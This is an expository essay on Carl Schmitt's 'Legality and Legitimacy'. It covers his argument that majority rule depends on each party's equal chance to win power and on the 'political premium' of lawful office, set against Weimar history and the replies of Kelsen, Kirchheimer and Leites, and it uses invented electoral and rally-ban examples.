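# Carl Schmitt on the equal chance to win power and the advantage of holding it lawfully

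## Germany in 1932 and the book that states the argument

*Legality and Legitimacy* is a short book on constitutional law by the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), published in 1932 and translated into English by Jeffrey Seitzer in 2004. Schmitt wrote it in the last full year of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in Germany after the First World War and destroyed by Adolf Hitler's government in 1933. In a chapter on majority rule, he argued that a defeated minority has reason to obey the majority only as long as every party keeps an equal chance of winning power. He added that whoever holds office lawfully has an extra advantage over rivals, a "political premium", and that a government can use it to end its rivals' chance without breaking any law.

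The argument is general, but Schmitt drew it from one constitution and from a parliament that had stopped working.

### How the Weimar constitution made law

The constitution of August 1919 was the first in German history to rest on popular sovereignty, as the historian Peter Caldwell recounts in *Popular Sovereignty and the Crisis of German Constitutional Law* (1997). Voters elected the national parliament, the Reichstag, for a four-year term. Under Article 68, the government or members of the Reichstag could introduce bills, and the Reichstag could pass them into law. A bill normally needed only a simple majority of the votes cast.

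Article 76 set a higher threshold for changing the constitution. Two-thirds of all members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour. An amendment could therefore pass with the votes of as few as four-ninths of all members. In a house of 608, 271 votes were enough if 406 members attended, which is under 45 per cent of the whole house.

Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary on the constitution, thought the power to amend it covered every article, including the ones that made Germany a democracy. His view fitted an older way of thinking among German lawyers, which Caldwell traces to Paul Laband, the dominant constitutional lawyer of the German Empire (1871–1918). Laband treated both the constitution and statutes as expressions of the state's will, so he saw nothing higher or more sacred in the constitution. On that view, a lawyer asks only whether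 the right body followed the right steps.

Article 48 covered emergencies. Its first paragraph allowed the president of the Reich to use armed force against a member state that failed in its duties. The second allowed him to take "necessary measures" when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, and to suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and the right of assembly. The text does not mention taxes or budgets, but by 1930 governments and most jurists accepted that the measures could include decrees with the force of a statute.

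The president had to repeal any such measure if the Reichstag demanded it. But under Article 25 he could dissolve the Reichstag, though only once for the same cause. New elections had to follow within sixty days, and in the meantime there was no sitting Reichstag to demand a repeal.

### The deadlock of 1930 to 1932

In March 1930 the last cabinet with a majority in the Reichstag collapsed. President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre party as chancellor, and Brüning governed without a majority. *July 1930*, a chronicle by the German history project Weimarer Republik, describes his attempt to cover the deficit that summer. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected his bill by 256 votes to 193. The government put a slightly altered version into force anyway, as an emergency decree under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted by 236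 to 221 to annul the decree. Brüning had the president dissolve the Reichstag, then issued the measure again by decree.

Within a few days the government had imposed by decree what parliament had refused to pass as a statute, and had dissolved parliament for objecting. It could cite an article of the constitution for each step, although lawyers disputed whether a budget gap was the kind of danger Article 48 covered.

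The election that followed, in September 1930, made things worse. The seat numbers in the table come from *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, a summary by the Bundestag, today's German parliament; the sums and percentages are calculated from them. The last column gives the combined total for the five parties that had formed the majority cabinet of 1928: the Social Democrats, the Centre, the Bavarian People's Party and two liberal parties.

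| Election | All seats | Nazis | Communists | Nazis and Communists together | Five parties of the 1928 cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 491 | 12 | 54 | 66 (13%) | 301 (61%) |
| September 1930 | 577 | 107 | 77 | 184 (32%) | 280 (49%) |
| July 1932 | 608 | 230 | 89 | 319 (52%) | 241 (40%) |
| November 1932 | 584 | 196 | 100 | 296 (51%) | 224 (38%) |

The Nazis and Communists both wanted to end the parliamentary system, but they wanted to replace it with opposite systems. The monarchist German National People's Party, with 41 seats in 1930, had also turned against parliamentary government. After September 1930 the old coalition could not have governed even if its members had settled their quarrels, because it was nine seats short of a majority. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats. They could bring down any cabinet and annul any decree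 but had no prospect of forming a government together, a situation German lawyers call a negative majority.

Brüning stayed in office after 1930 because the Social Democrats let him. In December of that year they voted against repealing a new batch of austerity decrees because, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, repeal might have led to another dissolution of parliament. They had also negotiated some relief for workers into the decrees. The president's power to dissolve parliament influenced the Social Democrats even when he did not use it. With the Nazis rising, they had good reason to fear an election, and they accepted decrees that they would hardly have voted for as bills.

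Lawmaking then moved from parliament to the president's office. The Reichstag passed 98 statutes in 1930, by the count of the jurist Schneider (1953), and in 1931 the government issued 42 emergency decrees. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* reports that the president used the article sixty times in 1932. Decrees and statutes differ too much in size for these counts to measure the shift exactly, but they leave little doubt about its direction. The shift had a partial precedent. Schneider points out that in 1923, with French and Belgian troops in the Ruhr and the currency collapsing, the Reichstag had itself authorised the government to legislate. That authorisation had a time limit, whereas after 1930 nobody could say when the arrangement would end.

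At the end of May 1932 Hindenburg dropped Brüning, and on 1 June he appointed Franz von Papen, who had almost no support in the Reichstag. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag again. According to the Bundestag, the election of 31 July was meant to give Papen a majority. It made the Nazis the largest party, with 37.4 per cent of the vote.

### Carl Schmitt in 1932

By 1932 Schmitt was one of the best-known constitutional lawyers in Germany. He had taught in Bonn and later in Berlin, and in the 1920s he had published on sovereignty, dictatorship and what he saw as the decay of parliaments. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) he argued that the president, not the courts, should protect the constitution.

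In 1924 the president dissolved the Reichstag because it could not produce a governing majority. Article 25 allowed only one dissolution for the same cause, but Schmitt argued in a short piece that year that it would not forbid another if the next Reichstag had no majority either. The piece is reprinted in his collected constitutional essays, *Verfassungsrechtliche Aufsätze aus den Jahren 1924–1954* (Schmitt, 1958). He reasoned that the article's drafters had imagined a parliament that took a clear position against the government, so that voters could decide between the two. They had not provided for a parliament too divided to take any position. In his view, the whole constitution presupposed a Reichstag able to act, and a second dissolution would only restore the condition on which the rule depended.

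The method is to identify the unstated condition behind a legal rule and then ask what is left of the rule when that condition fails. This can be illuminating, but it also tends to free the executive from the rule, as it did here. Schmitt used the same method on a larger scale in 1932, when he asked what conditions a minority's duty to obey depends on.

Schmitt was close to the people who governed by decree. He had been a friend since 1929 of Johannes Popitz, who was the senior official in the Reich finance ministry until that year, and he served the presidential governments as a legal adviser. On 20 July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Schmitt defended the Reich in the court case over the removal that October. He joined the Nazi party in May 1933, three months after Hitler took office.

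According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt later defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. In 1936, rivals who regarded him as a turncoat pushed him out of his influential positions. He never recanted, and he did not get another academic post after 1945.

Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt wrote *Legality and Legitimacy* to save the Weimar constitution or to replace it. George Schwab, an American scholar who knew Schmitt personally, thought he wanted to save it by having a strong president carry the republic through the crisis and keep its enemies from taking it over by lawful means. David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, thinks Schmitt wanted to replace it, and sees a continuity between his Weimar ideas of law and sovereignty and fascist ideology. When Schwab submitted his dissertation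 on Schmitt at Columbia University in the early 1960s, one of the examiners was Otto Kirchheimer, a former doctoral student of Schmitt's who had fled Germany in 1933. Kirchheimer thought the dissertation was trying to rehabilitate Schmitt and demanded a major revision.

Both camps can accept that in 1932 Schmitt wanted power to move from parliament to the president. They disagree about whether he meant this as a stopgap. His conduct before 1933 does not settle the question, because someone hoping to keep Hitler out through the president's powers could have given Papen much the same advice as someone who simply wanted to be rid of parliament. His later conduct is damning, but it is weak evidence of what he intended in July 1932. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a middle position, that in these late Weimar works his declared defence of the constitution is at times hard to distinguish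 from a call for a more authoritarian one. That seems about right, and it gives readers reason to be more wary of his remedy than of his diagnosis. Michael Stolleis, a historian of German public law, made the same distinction when he praised the book's analysis but called it unwise about political consequences.

### The book and its three main terms

In a prefatory note, Schmitt wrote that he finished the book on 10 July 1932, and it appeared in mid-August. In the five weeks between, Papen removed the Prussian government and Germany held the July election. Adair–Toteff (2022), in *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on "Legality" and "Legitimacy"*, suspects that Schmitt included the note out of caution, since the date places the book before Papen's action in Prussia. The election matters more to the book's argument. When Schmitt described how a party might win power lawfully and then shut out its rivals,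 the Nazis and Communists together had held less than a third of the seats in the last Reichstag, but by the time the book appeared they had won more than half.

The title came from Kirchheimer, then a 26-year-old Social Democrat, who had published an article under the same name earlier in 1932. In it he warned that German officials were replacing law with their own judgement of which aims were legitimate. Schmitt cited the article with approval for the claim that parliamentary democracy now rested on its legality alone. Adair-Toteff notes that Kirchheimer's remark was narrower and that Schmitt stretched it to fit his own theory.

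The book has an introduction on types of state, followed by two parts. "Legality and the Equal Chance for Achieving Political Power" is the second of two chapters in the first part, which covers the ordinary system of lawmaking. The chapter takes up about a dozen of the roughly ninety pages of the 1932 text in English translation. In the second part, Schmitt describes three "extraordinary lawgivers" that he found in the Weimar constitution beside the simple majority and saw as displacing the ordinary system: the two-thirds majority, the people voting in a referendum, and the president acting under Article 48.

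Three terms carry the argument.

An act has *legality* when the body the law designates performs it by the procedure the law prescribes. Brüning's deficit bill of July 1930, for example, failed by 256 to 193. If 32 members had changed sides, the same tax increases would have become law with no change to the text.

*Legitimacy* is whatever besides legality makes a government rightful, or leads people to accept it as rightful. Hindenburg had it because he was directly elected. More than nineteen million Germans voted for him in April 1932, and he could claim to speak for the people in a way that no coalition in the Reichstag could. Legality and legitimacy overlap. The sociologist Max Weber had counted belief in legal rules as one of several sources of legitimacy, and Schmitt knew this, but he argued that in Germany the two no longer coincided. Few American lawyers would have described the problem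 this way. Jacobson and Schlink, in *Weimar*, an anthology of the period's legal theory, suggest why a German might: the American constitution created the state, whereas the German state was older than any constitution. German jurists could therefore ask, in a crisis, what the state rested on if the constitution failed.

A *parliamentary legislative state*, in Schmitt's terms, is one in which law is whatever parliament enacts by the set procedure. He classified states by the centre of their activity, as he had in *The Transition to the Total State* (Schmitt, 1931). In a jurisdictional state, such as the medieval state, that centre is the judge. In a governmental state it is the ruler who commands, and in an administrative state it is the official who takes whatever measure the situation seems to need. In a legislative state it is the general rule, and those who exercise power do so "in the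 name of the law" rather than in their own name. Germany in 1928, when a majority cabinet governed through statutes, is a fair example. Schmitt judged that by 1932 the measures of an administrative state were displacing those statutes.

In a state of this kind, 51 members out of 100 can turn their will into law on any subject, and the other 49 have to obey it. They cannot challenge the law on the basis of its content, because its validity does not depend on its content.

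## Why majority rule needs an equal chance for every party

In the chapter on the equal chance, Schmitt asked why those 49 should obey the law if its merits are not the reason. His answer can be set out in six steps, though he did not number them.

1. Since the majority can give a law any content, the content cannot be what justifies the law.
2. The old right to resist a tyrant disappears. A majority that keeps to the procedure acts lawfully whatever it does, so nobody can lawfully resist it.
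3. When 51 outvote 49, the 51 simply rule the 49. The count shows which side is larger, and this alone gives the losers no reason to accept the result.
4. They would have a reason if the people were so alike in substance that a vote only brought out what all of them wanted. They would also have one if they could become the majority themselves.
5. A people as divided as the Germans of 1932 are not alike in that way. The equal chance of every party to win a majority is then the only principle of justice that this kind of legality has left.
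6. A legal system that takes no position on the content of laws cannot take one on the aims of parties. It must give the equal chance to every party, whatever its aims.

Schmitt argued that a minority's duty to obey depends on every party having an equal chance to win power. He did not claim that the Weimar Republic had secured that chance.

### Valid laws and justified laws

A law can be valid without being justified. An unfair tax, for example, is still valid if parliament passed it correctly. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, Schmitt's main opponent in legal theory, based his work on separating validity from justification. In a 1929 essay on legal formalism, included in Jacobson and Schlink's anthology, he wrote that where the constitution leaves the legislature free, only morality or justice can legitimise the laws it passes.

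Schmitt was right that a law's validity does not depend on its content, but that does not mean the equal chance is the losers' only reason to obey. They may also obey because they find the law tolerable or think disorder would be worse. Schmitt could reply that the minority and the majority disagree about exactly these merits, and that a neutral legal system cannot settle the disagreement for them. That reply supports the narrower claim that the equal chance is a reason to obey that losers can accept while still thinking the law is bad.

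The Weimar parliament was also less free than the parliament in Schmitt's model. In a chapter for a constitutional handbook, also published in 1932, Schmitt himself treated the guarantees of personal liberty, the home, private correspondence and free opinion as unalterable. Adair–Toteff reports that Kirchheimer drew on this chapter in his reply to the book.

### Whether a majority can be a tyrant

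Older writers on tyranny distinguished the usurper, who had no title to rule, from the rightful king who abused his power. Schmitt argued that under pure majority rule only the usurper, a government without a majority, can be a tyrant. A majority cannot abuse its power in any sense the law recognises, because whatever it enacts becomes law.

Kirchheimer had given a similar account in the article that gave Schmitt his title. He wrote that subjects once claimed a right of resistance against absolute monarchs, and that democracies dropped it because the governors and the governed were supposed to be the same people. He thought citizens had received the rule of law in exchange, under which one body makes the laws and another applies them, so officials have to follow rules they did not write. This protects citizens from lawless officials, but it does much less to protect the 49 percent from the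 51 percent who write the rules. On that point, this step in Schmitt's argument holds unless a constitution limits what the 51 percent can enact.

### Kelsen's case from freedom

Kelsen gave the losing 49 percent a reason to accept defeat even if they do not resemble the other 51 percent. In *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929), also in the anthology, he started from the resentment people feel at taking orders from an equal. He argued that a society needs binding rules, so nobody can be entirely free of them. The best it can do is keep the number of people living under rules they reject as small as possible.

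Requiring unanimity might be the safest way to achieve this for people founding a state from nothing. But almost everyone is born into a state that already has laws, so it matters more how hard those laws are to change. If a change needs everyone's consent, a single person can hold all the others under a law they want to repeal.

If repealing a law takes 67 votes in a group of 100 citizens, 34 supporters can keep it in force against the other 66. If 40 votes were enough to change it, 40 people could impose a change on 60. With a threshold of 51, no more than 50 people can be on the losing side of any decision. Kelsen concluded that the simple majority comes closest to the idea of freedom.

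Kelsen insisted on deriving majority rule from freedom because he saw the weakness of deriving it from equality. Three years before Schmitt's book, he conceded that if the only argument for the majority is that each person counts for one, the principle is mechanical and little more than a formal version of "might makes right".

Justifying majority rule by how few people it overrules works well for a single vote, but less well for a series. Suppose 100 citizens vote ten times and 49 of them lose each time. If the losses are spread evenly, each citizen loses about five times. If the same 49 always lose, they lose ten times each and the other 51 never lose. The total is 490 defeats in both cases, so counting only how many people are overruled gives no reason to object to a permanent minority, the case that worried Schmitt.

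Kelsen pointed out that a person who votes with the majority and then changes his mind must find a new majority before he is free again. If so, freedom over time depends on being able to win future votes. This idea is close to Schmitt's equal chance, and Kelsen reached it without assuming anything about what the people have in common.

Kelsen also denied that parliamentary majorities usually dictate. A majority can exist only if there is a minority, and a minority with no influence would eventually stop taking part. Both sides therefore have reason to compromise, and Kelsen suggested the name "majority-minority principle" for what actually happens in parliaments. In December 1930 the Social Democrats agreed to tolerate Brüning's government in return for some relief for workers, which fits this description fairly well. But the majority has this reason to compromise only if it wants the minority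 to stay.

### Whether the people must be alike

Schmitt called decision by simple majority "sensible and tolerable" only on the assumption that the whole people is alike in substance. In that case the vote does not really overrule the losers, because it only reveals what they wanted all along as members of the same people.

Kelsen thought no such people existed. National, religious and economic conflicts divide every population, he wrote, and what politicians call the people is closer to a bundle of groups. The only unity he found was legal, in that the same laws apply to everyone. He was suspicious of appeals to an "organic" common interest above the parties because he thought they usually disguised the rule of one interest group. In his view, isolated individuals could gain influence only through parties, and organising people into parties made compromise between their interests possible.

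Some Marxists had made a claim much like Schmitt's. They argued that majority rule suits only a society whose members share all their basic interests, and that it cannot settle a conflict between classes. Kelsen answered that no society starts out in harmony, that people have to create harmony repeatedly through compromise, and that even a minor difference can grow into a vital one. He thought those who rejected majority rule on this ground were really rejecting compromise and wanted to win by force.

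Kelsen, too, thought some likeness was necessary. He wrote that the majority and the minority must be able to understand each other, which requires "a society with a relatively homogeneous culture", above all a common language. In states with several nationalities, he wanted the central parliament to leave cultural questions to each national community. He asked only for enough likeness to make bargaining possible, which was less than Schmitt wanted, since Schmitt's standard would have left little need to bargain.

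Schmitt's condition that citizens already agree in substance is hard to accept. If they did, they would need votes only on technical questions. People need a rule for deciding because they disagree, so it is odd to say that majority rule is tolerable only where there is little to decide. It is more plausible to require only that losers share with winners a willingness to abide by the result, but the equal chance was supposed to explain that willingness.

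Kirchheimer had once been closer to Schmitt on this. According to de Miguel Bárcena (2023), in *Lo legal y lo legítimo*, he began by applying his teacher's concepts, including democratic homogeneity, and criticised the Weimar constitution as unable to produce a homogeneous democracy that served the working class. De Miguel Bárcena dates their break to the publication of Schmitt's book in the summer of 1932, but Buchstein (2024), in *Enduring Enmity*, argues that they had been enemies since they met in 1926.

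By 1933 Kirchheimer was attacking the demand for homogeneity. He did so in *Remarks on Carl Schmitt's Legality and Legitimacy*, a long reply to Schmitt's book that he wrote with Nathan Leites, a student in Berlin who later became an expert on the Soviet Union. According to Adair–Toteff, they separated the freedoms citizens use in politics, such as those of the press, opinion and association, from private freedoms such as property and religion. They argued that democracy depends on the political freedoms because people cannot form a common will without them. None of these freedoms requires citizens to be alike, and they agreed with Kelsen that majority decision secures the most freedom.

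They added that many democracies had coped with crises, and gave Germany between 1925 and 1929 as one example. The cabinet of 1928 gives their claim some support, since Social Democrats, Catholics and liberals governed together despite disagreeing about religion, property and the schools. Division alone, then, does not make majority rule unworkable. But the economy was recovering in those years, so the example does not show how much division a parliament can function with when there is less to share out.

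Kirchheimer and Leites also asked what Schmitt would put in place of majority rule. Under an authoritarian president, both the 51 per cent and the 49 per cent would have to submit, with nobody left to check the president. Anyone who objects to rule by 51 per cent because the rest have not consented therefore has a stronger objection to rule by one man, though this does not answer the complaint of the 49 per cent.

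### Formal and material chances

In the most important part of their reply, Kirchheimer and Leites complained that Schmitt never defined the equal chance precisely and shifted between two meanings. A party has an equal chance in the *formal* sense if the same rules apply to it as to its rivals, so its votes count the same and its members may stand for office, speak and organise. It has an equal chance in the *material* sense if it is as likely as its rivals to win a majority.

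The German word *Chance* can mean an opening or a likelihood, so it is easy to slide from equal rules to equal odds. Schmitt took the term from Max Weber, who favoured it and, according to Adair–Toteff, used it for both risks and opportunities. The ambiguity matters because the law can secure equal rules but not equal odds. A parliamentary state can therefore provide what Schmitt asked for if he meant equal rules. But if he meant equal odds, no parliamentary state has ever provided them, and it would be unfair to treat this as a special failure of Weimar.

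Parties can be equal under the law and still have very unequal chances of winning. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and a party needs more than 500 votes to win. The law treats parties A and B exactly alike, but 480 people always vote for A and 380 always vote for B, out of class, religion or habit. The other 140 decide late and tend to move together, so any split among them is as likely as any other. A needs 21 of these late deciders and B needs 121, so B wins about one election in seven.

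Now suppose that A's supporters own most of the newspapers, and that at least 14 of the late deciders therefore always vote for A. B can then win at most 126 of them and still needs 121, so it wins about one election in 21, although no law has changed. Finally, suppose A uses its majority to ban B's meetings in one region, so that B cannot win 28 of the late deciders. B can then win at most 112 and always loses.

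| What holds B back | Do the same rules apply to both parties? | B's likelihood of winning one election | B's likelihood of winning at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer loyal voters | Yes | 14% | 54% |
| Fewer loyal voters and a hostile press | Yes | 5% | 22% |
| Fewer loyal voters and a ban on meetings in one region | No | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the result of one election does not affect the next. With an election every four years, five elections take about as long as a child takes to reach voting age.

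To make parties A and B equally likely to win when more voters prefer A, a legislature would have to give B's votes more weight or stop A from appealing to people who want to vote for it. Either measure would make the rules unequal. Equal odds and equal rules are possible together only if the voters happen to be evenly divided, which is a good reason to accept Kirchheimer and Leites's conclusion that fully realising the equal chance is utopian.

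Equal odds look even stranger in real party systems. The Bavarian People's Party sought votes in one region and could never have won a majority of the Reichstag alone, but it sat in the cabinet of 1928 as a coalition partner. The Nazis and Communists could not form a government from their negative majority of July 1932. Minority parties may fail to combine because they disagree with each other, as Kirchheimer and Leites pointed out, and such a failure does not make the electoral law unfair to them.

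They did allow that property affects a party's prospects. If money and newspapers already made chances unequal in the calm years of the republic, then unequal chances alone cannot release a minority from its duty to obey, since otherwise hardly any minority would ever have had that duty. But the concession also means that equal rules are not enough for a fair contest. A defender of parliamentary government who cares only about the rules has to explain why B should be content with one election in 21.

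Kirchheimer and Leites also cited the two-thirds rule of Article 76 against the idea that a 51 per cent majority has unlimited power. Under that rule, a bare majority could not change the terms on which parties competed, at least where the constitution itself set them. Kelsen had defended this kind of rule on theoretical grounds. He argued that when a constitution lists basic rights and requires a special majority to restrict them, it protects a large minority from the majority as well as the individual from the state. In some conditions, he held, requiring a special majority comes closer to the idea of freedom than requiring only a simple one.

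The two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments did limit the majority, but less than it seems to. It protected a minority with 49 votes in 100 but not one with 30, and only if the minority turned up to vote. It did not cover ordinary statutes, which can affect a rival's prospects a good deal without amending the constitution. Someone who accepts Schmitt's premises can also say that 67 votes are still only a count. A higher threshold makes it harder for a majority to impose its will, but it gives those who still lose no new reason to think the result just.

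Adair–Toteff found no sign that Schmitt ever answered the reply.

### If the equal chance is a matter of degree

If "chance" means likelihood, it can be larger or smaller, which complicates Schmitt's argument. He reasoned as if the equal chance either existed or did not, and as if the duty to obey held only while it existed. But in the example, B's chance falls from 14 per cent to 5 per cent with no obvious point at which its voters stop owing obedience. Schmitt gave no threshold, and it is hard to see what one could be based on.

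Schmitt's argument still holds when a party has no chance of winning. A party that wins one election in seven can tell its voters to wait, and they will more likely than not see it in office within five elections. At one in 21 they need more patience, but waiting becomes pointless only at zero. In the example, the ban on meetings reduces B's chance by fewer percentage points than the newspapers do, but the ban removes the reason to wait. This part of Schmitt's case does not depend on equal odds or on a homogeneous people, and Kelsen's remark about finding a new majority supports it. The procedure gives a minority that can never win or bargain no reason to obey, although the minority may have other reasons.

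It also matters who lowered the chance. B has few loyal voters because most people prefer A, and B has no grounds for complaint about that. The hostile press is a harder case, since private owners caused the disadvantage and parliament left it alone. The ban is the clearest wrong, because the majority held the power to make law only on the understanding that others could win it, and used that power to stop them. A state could not guarantee equal odds, but it could meet the more modest requirement that majorities not use their lawmaking power to worsen their rivals' prospects. That requirement would apply to parties whatever their aims, though whether it should protect a party that means to abolish the equal chance is a separate question.

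Kirchheimer and Leites thought the struggle over the equal chance was as much political as legal, and the example supports this view. A court can strike down the ban on B's meetings because the unequal rule is in the statute. The advantage that Schmitt called the premium is much harder to challenge in court, because it can reduce a rival's likelihood of winning while every party keeps the same formal rights.

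## The three advantages that come with holding office lawfully

In the summer of 1932 Papen had no majority in the Reichstag to pass laws. But he had the premium, the advantage of being the lawful government, and from 20 July the Prussian police took their orders from him.

In the chapter on the equal chance, Schmitt wrote that the premium on holding power lawfully always has three parts. The government interprets the vague terms in the law, such as "danger" or "emergency". In doubtful cases, everyone else presumes that it has acted legally. Officials carry out its orders at once, even when a rival can challenge them in court and may later win.

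Short accounts of the book tend to treat the three advantages as one. The German political scientist Voigt (2015), in *Legalität ohne Legitimität?*, ties the premium to the governing majority's monopoly of legality, which a reader could easily take to mean its power to make law. The Italian lawyer Pisano, in *Schmitt contro Schmitt*, describes a "presumption of conformity" that covers every act of those in power and that opponents cannot dispute without putting themselves outside the law. But Schmitt assumed that opponents could lawfully dispute an order in court. Their difficulty is that the police enforce the order while the judges are still considering it. If the premium were only this presumption, changing the burden of proof would remove it, but because orders also take effect at once, opponents need a fast court as well.

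In an invented case, a country votes on day 30. On day 5, after a fight at one opposition party rally, the interior minister bans all of the party's rallies until the vote, calling them a danger to public order. The party sues the same day. On day 60, the court finds that one fight did not justify the ban and annuls it.

### Deciding what counts as a danger

The minister relies on a statute that lets her ban rallies if they endanger public order. "Public order" is an indeterminate concept, a legal term that someone must interpret before applying. Schmitt's other examples included "danger", "emergency", "necessary measures" and hostility to the constitution. He thought no state could do without such terms, and he was surely right, because a legislature cannot list in advance every disturbance the police may face. But he added that these terms get their content only when someone applies them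 to a situation. In politically important cases, the government usually applies them.

Suppose 3,000 people attended the rally and four ended up in hospital. The minister could find a danger only in that hall, throughout that town, or wherever the party meets. Lawyers could argue for each reading, and she picks the last, although it is the hardest to defend. She may be sincere, since people tend to find their opponents' crowds more alarming than their own. The opposition leader may believe just as sincerely that the governing party's rallies are the dangerous ones, but his opinion has no legal effect. The opposition may have voted for the statute, but it no longer has any say in what the words mean.

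Brüning's government had done something similar on a larger scale when it interpreted the "necessary measures" of Article 48 to include closing a budget gap.

Schmitt raised the problem in October 1932, at the court hearing on Papen's removal of the Prussian government. He asked who decides whether a party is illegal. The answer could determine whether the party's members could work as civil servants, or whether a private employer had grounds to dismiss them. He said several powerful parties in Germany were calling each other illegal or enemies of the state, and he wanted a government independent of the parties to decide. That would have moved the power to interpret from a party cabinet to a presidential one without reducing it.

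More precise statutes would reduce this advantage. According to Scheuerman's *The End of Law* (2020), mainstream liberal theory requires laws, at a minimum, to be general, relatively clear, public, prospective and stable. Clarity matters most here because vague laws give officials and judges discretion. If the statute let the minister ban only a single rally, for at most 48 hours and on written evidence of planned violence, she could not interpret it to justify a national ban after one fight. But she would need ten orders if violence broke out in ten towns, and she might have no power against an unforeseen threat.

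Courts can also narrow the minister's choice by deciding for themselves what "public order" means, instead of asking only whether her reading was possible. This transfers part of the premium to the judges, who then have to make the same kind of judgement about the same vague words, though unlike the minister they are not competing for votes on day 30.

### The benefit of the doubt

After the minister signs the ban but before any court rules on it, the hall's owner has to decide whether to open and the police have to decide whether to block the entrance. If people treated every disputed order as void, anyone could stop a tax demand or a quarantine by objecting to it. So legal systems commonly treat an official act as lawful until somebody shows that it is not, and most people do the same out of habit.

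The minister benefits from this without doing anything further, while the party has to hire lawyers, find witnesses and persuade a court. If a court hears a hundred disputes of this kind and finds the evidence evenly balanced in ten, the government wins all ten because of the presumption of legality. Vague terms increase this effect because they produce more doubtful cases than precise ones.

The party could call the ban illegal and ignore it. It may be right about the law, but voters will see the police breaking up a forbidden meeting, and the minister can point to the scuffle as proof of the danger. Pisano is right at least that an opponent who defies the order looks like a lawbreaker, whatever a court decides later. The party can avoid that impression only by obeying the order and giving up its rallies.

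A legislature can reverse the presumption for particular kinds of order. It might provide, for example, that a ban on a party's rallies in the month before a vote lapses after two days unless the minister proves the danger to a judge. She would then lose the ten balanced cases she now wins. Extending the rule to all official acts would bring back the problem of the tax demand, so the reversal makes sense only for orders that affect the government's competitors.

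### Enforcement before judgment

On day 60 the opposition wins its case completely, but it has still lost 25 days of campaigning, from day 5 to day 29. The loss runs from the day the ban began until the ban ends or the vote is held, whichever comes first. Any ruling after the vote on day 30 therefore leaves the same loss, whether it comes on day 31 or day 600. The court could perhaps order a new election, but the party would probably have to prove that the ban had changed the result, which is hard to do.

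The obvious remedy is interim relief, a court order that suspends an official act until the judges decide the case. If the court suspends the ban on day 9, the party loses only four days. But the minister can respond, as the last two rows of the table show.

| What happens in the invented case | Campaign days lost, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| The court annuls the ban on day 60 and grants no interim relief | 25 |
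| The court suspends the ban on day 9 | 4 |
| The court suspends each ban after four days, and the minister issues a new one the day after each suspension | 20 |
| The minister waits until day 25 to issue the ban, and the court suspends it on day 29 | 4 of the last 5 |

Interim relief is therefore effective against a single ban, but much less effective against a minister who keeps finding new grounds. To stop her, the court would have to forbid further bans on similar grounds, and the police would have to obey the court instead of the minister. The last row shows another weakness, which is that the minister can choose which days the party loses. The party loses no more days than it would with an early ban, but the final days may matter more than the first.

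A judge who hears the case on day 9 also has little evidence. She risks either suspending a justified ban, in which case people may get hurt at the next rally, or leaving an unjustified ban in force while the party loses campaign days it cannot recover. If she starts from the presumption of legality, she will tend to leave the ban in place when the evidence is thin, as it usually is this early in a case. A right to ask for interim relief therefore does little to help the opposition unless the judge also gives weight to those lost days.

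The Prussian case shows the same problem with much larger stakes. The ministers whom Papen had removed asked the constitutional court for an interim order. The court refused on 25 July 1932, six days before the Reichstag election. In October it accepted part of their case, ruling that the Reich could not take away Prussia's right to represent itself in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the German states. By then Papen's commissioners had been running Prussia's administration and police for three months.

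### Quiet times and crises

Schmitt thought the premium could be calculated fairly well in calm, normal times, but not at all in abnormal ones. In a calm country, the police and the courts have dealt with hundreds of rallies, and everyone knows roughly what they mean by danger. Suppose the police ban two opposition rallies in every hundred, and the courts reinstate one of the two in time. The opposition can plan to lose one rally in a hundred, book another hall, and still tell its supporters that their turn will come.

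In a crisis, past practice is a poor guide to how a government will use its powers. The government issues orders more quickly, they cover more people, and each one changes the situation before the next. When it bans rallies, for example, some people hold them anyway, and it can then cite those rallies as grounds for arrests. When the Reichstag rejected Brüning's deficit bill, its members could not know how broadly the president would interpret Article 48.

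Uncertainty about how many rallies it will lose affects a minority's reason to obey more than the number it actually loses. A party that expects to lose one rally in a hundred knows what it will give up by obeying. If it cannot rule out losing all of them, it cannot tell its voters whether waiting makes sense, even if the government ends up doing very little. This uncertainty can also make a rival less willing to hand over power, though that depends on what it expects the other side to do in office.

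"Emergency" is one of the indeterminate concepts, so a government can to some extent create the conditions in which its premium is largest, although Schmitt's contrast makes an abnormal situation sound like something a government merely has to live through. In the invented case, the minister decides on day 5 whether a fight counts as a crisis of public order.

Lawyers who argued against Schmitt in October 1932 objected that legal rules exist precisely for times of difficulty, and that everyone who lives under a legal order has a right to be able to work out in advance what will happen. They complained that adapting the reading of the constitution to each situation would permit almost anything. Their account of what law is for seems right, especially since the weaker side needs the rules most when the stronger side has reason to ignore them. It counts against using Schmitt's observation as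 a reason to give the president more freedom, but it does not refute the observation itself, which concerned how much a rival can in fact foresee.

### How much room the law really leaves

All this assumes that legal terms leave the government a real choice. Scheuerman agrees that they often do, and thinks that arguably no jurist has had more to say about this indeterminacy than Schmitt. But he is among the critics who say Schmitt exaggerated it, and he objects above all to the conclusions Schmitt drew from it. Schmitt thought liberal law was inherently flawed by indeterminacy and that an authoritarian order had to replace it, and after 1933 he tried to provide a Nazi one.

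Most legal philosophers now take a more moderate view. H. L. A. Hart, the English philosopher of law, accepted that rules sometimes fail to settle a case, but he held that they govern what courts do over most of the law. A court can apply a tax deadline, for example, without interpreting a vague term like "danger". Even a rule that uses such a term can settle some cases while leaving others open. A crowd throwing petrol bombs clearly endangers public order, and a group of pensioners meeting in a library clearly does not.

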